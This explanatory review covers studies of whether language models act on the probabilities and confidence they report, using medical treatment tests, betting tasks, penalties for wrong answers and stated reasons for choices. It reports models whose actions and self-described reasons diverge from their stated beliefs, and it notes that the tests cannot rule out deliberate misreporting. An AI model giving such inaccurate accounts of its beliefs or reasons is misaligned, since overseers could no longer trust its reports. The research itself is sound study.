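In a simpler hypothetical case, a model either treats a patient or doesn't. It gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of illness, and 30 of them turn out to be ill.

| | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 45 | 18 | 40% |
| Not treated | 55 | 12 | 22% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The reported probability of 30% is perfectly calibrated, but the patients the model treated were ill almost twice as often as the others. Its choices therefore used information in the patients' descriptions that the reported probability did not reflect.

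Yamin and colleagues' first test, which we can call the information test, looks for such gaps. Among patients with the same reported probability p, the action should carry no further information about who is ill:

P(ill | p, action) = P(ill | p)

This test requires no assumptions about what the model wants. A cautious doctor might treat every patient with a 30% chance of illness, and a doctor who worries about side effects might treat none of them, but both would pass. If a choice depends only on the belief and on fixed goals, any differences in treatment among these patients come from chance and are unrelated to which of them are ill.

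The mathematical version covers a wide range of imperfect decision-makers. Each one sets the probability q(a) of taking each action a so as to maximise

Σ q(a) × [p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, well)] − C(q)

Here u is the value of an action when the patient is ill or well. C is a penalty that allows for some randomness, or for staying close to a default habit. The patient's description affects this formula only through p, so the information test follows for any u and C.

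A model that picked its probabilities and actions at random would also pass, because its actions would carry no information. The order test rules this out by requiring choices to shift in order as the reported probability rises. With only two actions, the share of patients treated must keep moving in one direction. A model fails if it treats 10% of the patients it rates at 20%, 60% of those at 50% and 30% of those at 80%.

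With three actions, deferring can sensibly become more common and then less common, so the order test puts the actions on a common scale. Let d(a) = u(a, ill) − u(a, well), the extra value of an action when the patient is ill. The average of d over the model's choices,

Σ q(a) × d(a)

must then never fall as p rises. The researchers don't know d, so they search for any values that make the average rise, and a model fails only if none do. This has an odd consequence. A model that diagnosed illness only in the patients it rated healthiest would pass, as if that were its goal.

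Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when it behaves as some decision-maker of this general kind would if they believed the reported probabilities. Passing therefore doesn't prove that the model itself believes them. A model that halved every probability before reporting it would still pass, because the halved numbers would sort the patients correctly. Yamin and colleagues accept that the tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

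### Results for four conditions

The researchers used heart disease data from electrocardiogram records and diabetes data from a large American telephone survey. For fever and colic in children, they used statistical models built by an expert in paediatrics. Each condition had 200 cases with known outcomes, and they repeated the questions five times. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout, an open Meta model.

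All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the information test. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the average squared error. Negative numbers mean adding it made the predictions slightly worse.

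| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but not for heart disease. A small percentage reduction in error can also correspond to a gap that matters to patients. In the invented example, adding the action reduces the squared error by only 4%, from 0.210 to 0.202, although 40% of the treated patients were ill compared with 22% of the rest.

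On the order test, nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear shift in choices as the probability rose. Another six were consistent with a weaker version, in which choices may stay level but not reverse. Only Llama on fever clearly failed. The shift was weakest for diabetes, which suggests another explanation for the zeros in the table. A model that makes nearly the same choice for every patient passes the information test trivially, because a constant choice can't carry information.

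Some of the failures may also come from noise rather than hidden knowledge. When the researchers repeated the same question, the reported probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If a model's belief is 35% but it reports 30%, its action in another conversation provides a second reading of the same belief, and two noisy readings predict better than one.

Smolin and Wilder reduced this problem by inferring each belief from 16 answers instead of one. For capable models, the information left over in the decisions was then below 5% on a relative scale where the invented example would score 15%. But the inferred belief is based partly on the decisions, which makes this version of the test easier to pass.

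"What is the probability that they have diabetes?" is a question about the world. The failures therefore measure how much such questions leave out about a model's beliefs, which seems to be fairly little for strong models. Smolin and Wilder also found that, for the best models, one reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from the other answers.

Neither study shows whether a belief question would do better or worse than a probability question. Researchers could test this by asking "How strongly do you believe that this patient has diabetes?" in a third conversation, then checking whether the model's action adds less information beyond the stated belief or beyond the stated probability. This would compare the two questions without using either one as the standard.

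### Whether the choice reflects a goal or the wording

One objection is that a choice may reflect a model's goals or the wording of the prompt instead of its beliefs. Wilder accepts in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour. Yamin and colleagues reply that their tests allow for any fixed goals, including a preference for deferring whenever a mistake would have serious consequences. They also prove that the information test holds for people who fear losses more than they value gains, or who exaggerate small probabilities, because the patient still affects these people's choices only through their beliefs.

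The reply assumes that the value of an action can depend only on whether the patient is ill, not on anything else about them. Suppose a model gives an old and a young patient the same 30% chance of being ill but treats only the old one, because it considers a missed illness worse at that age. If the old patients given 30% are in fact ill more often than the young ones, the model fails the information test even though it reported its belief accurately. Yamin and colleagues answer that nobody could tell this model apart from one that believes the old patient is more likely to be ill, so they count the difference as belief. Without some such rule, any set of decisions could be explained by saying that the model wanted to treat exactly the patients it treated. But the rule is a choice about how to use the word "belief", and doctors have good reasons to weigh age.

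A better way to deal with unknown goals is to state the goal in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder put the same decision about screening for kidney disease in three ways:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy person.

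Someone who wants the best average result should say yes in all three cases if 2p ≥ 1 − p, which means p ≥ 1/3. Weaker models' cut-offs varied with the prompt, and these models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. In the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, these differences largely disappeared, and its cut-offs were the closest to the instructed ones. The objection about wording therefore applies to weak models, but much less to strong ones.

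Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the probability question affected the answers. They told the models they would be scored by squared error, a rule under which reporting one's true belief is the best strategy. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the probabilities about as much as repeating the original question did. Llama's answers moved by about 22 percentage points, more than twice its usual variation.

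### Betting against a reported belief

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger conflicts when they asked seven models to bet. They took 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence both from a probability it stated and from the token probabilities of "T" and "F" when the prompt asked whether the model thought the event would happen. They then showed the model the market's probability and had it bet up to $100.

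Whether a bet is good depends on its price as well as the probability of winning. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability for an event and the market probability is 20%. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens then costs 20 cents, but its expected value at the model's probability is 30 cents. The model should bet on the event even though its probability for the event is below 50%.

At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its reported confidence implied, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side in most cases. Each model usually chose the same side under two different instructions about how to value money, so the bets weren't random. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models act consistently, but not on the confidence they report.

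They had checked that the models understood betting by offering odds on a fair coin, and all except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side every time. But this check can't detect the natural mistake of betting on the outcome that seems likelier instead of the one that is underpriced, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. The forecasting prompt may also have influenced the bets, since its worked example ended with a bet on "Yes". These results are therefore weaker evidence of a gap between belief and action than they first appear. They also come from older models, the strongest of which were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that newer models handle bets much better.

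Two simpler tests gave milder results. In one, models could search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. In the other, a user challenged the model's answer. Models generally searched more often and yielded to the user's challenge more often when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and in the search test it was close to zero for some models.

The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the three kinds of test, so better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent. This figure is rough because it comes from only seven models, but it suggests that a model can report accurate probabilities and still not act on them.

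### Declining to answer when mistakes are costly

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used a decision with an explicit goal and no market. A model earned 1 point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If its confidence is c, answering is worthwhile when

c − λ(1 − c) ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99% confident.

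The models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67%. When the penalty was 10 or more, its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

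Unknown goals can't easily explain this, because the prompt gave the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong habit of always answering. They also admit that a model's real confidence might match its decisions better than its stated confidence does.

By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicted when four models declined to answer. Stated confidence and calibrated token probability each improved the prediction, although they correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The two findings are compatible if models tend to decline the questions they are least sure of but don't require more confidence to answer when mistakes are penalized more heavily. Such a model would pass Yamin and colleagues' order test, which checks the direction in which choices shift, not the confidence level at which the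 model starts declining.

Stated confidence predicts whether a model will decline to answer better than it predicts whether its answer is correct. It may therefore partly reflect how inclined the model is to answer, as well as its belief about the answer. Kumaran found no comparable gap for calibrated token probability.

### The reasons a model gives

A model can also describe its own decision, for instance by naming the consideration that mattered most. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons a model gave with the pattern of its choices. In one task, the model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients take it. Each drug was better than the other in at least one respect. Other tasks concerned public policies and software.

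For each model, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems per task to estimate how much weight its choices gave to each attribute:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + Σ weight × (A's level − B's level)

Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 1, the constant is zero, and the drugs are otherwise equal. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose B, with safety as the main reason.

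These formulas predicted the choices of four small models on new problems 80.4% of the time, with each model tested both with and without reasoning. The attribute a model named as most important matched the formula's only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches were close calls, in which two attributes mattered almost equally. The model's answer differed from the formula's in 42% of the closest quarter of cases and 11% of the clearest quarter.

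The stated reasons weren't arbitrary. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. But in 314 cases where the stated reason and the formula disagreed, the formula better indicated what affected the choice. Removing the attribute it identified changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named.

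In a new conversation, Freedman and Toni also asked each model to score how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. The highest-scoring attribute matched the formula 61.3% of the time, so having just made the choice does not seem to have helped the models identify what drove it.

These weights describe priorities more than beliefs about what is true, since someone can rank safety above efficacy without being right or wrong about either drug. The study is still relevant to beliefs because models had to report on themselves when they named the reason for a choice, whereas Yamin and colleagues' models only had to assess a patient. The two results are on different scales, so they can't show whether self-reports or patient assessments are closer to what guides a model's decisions.
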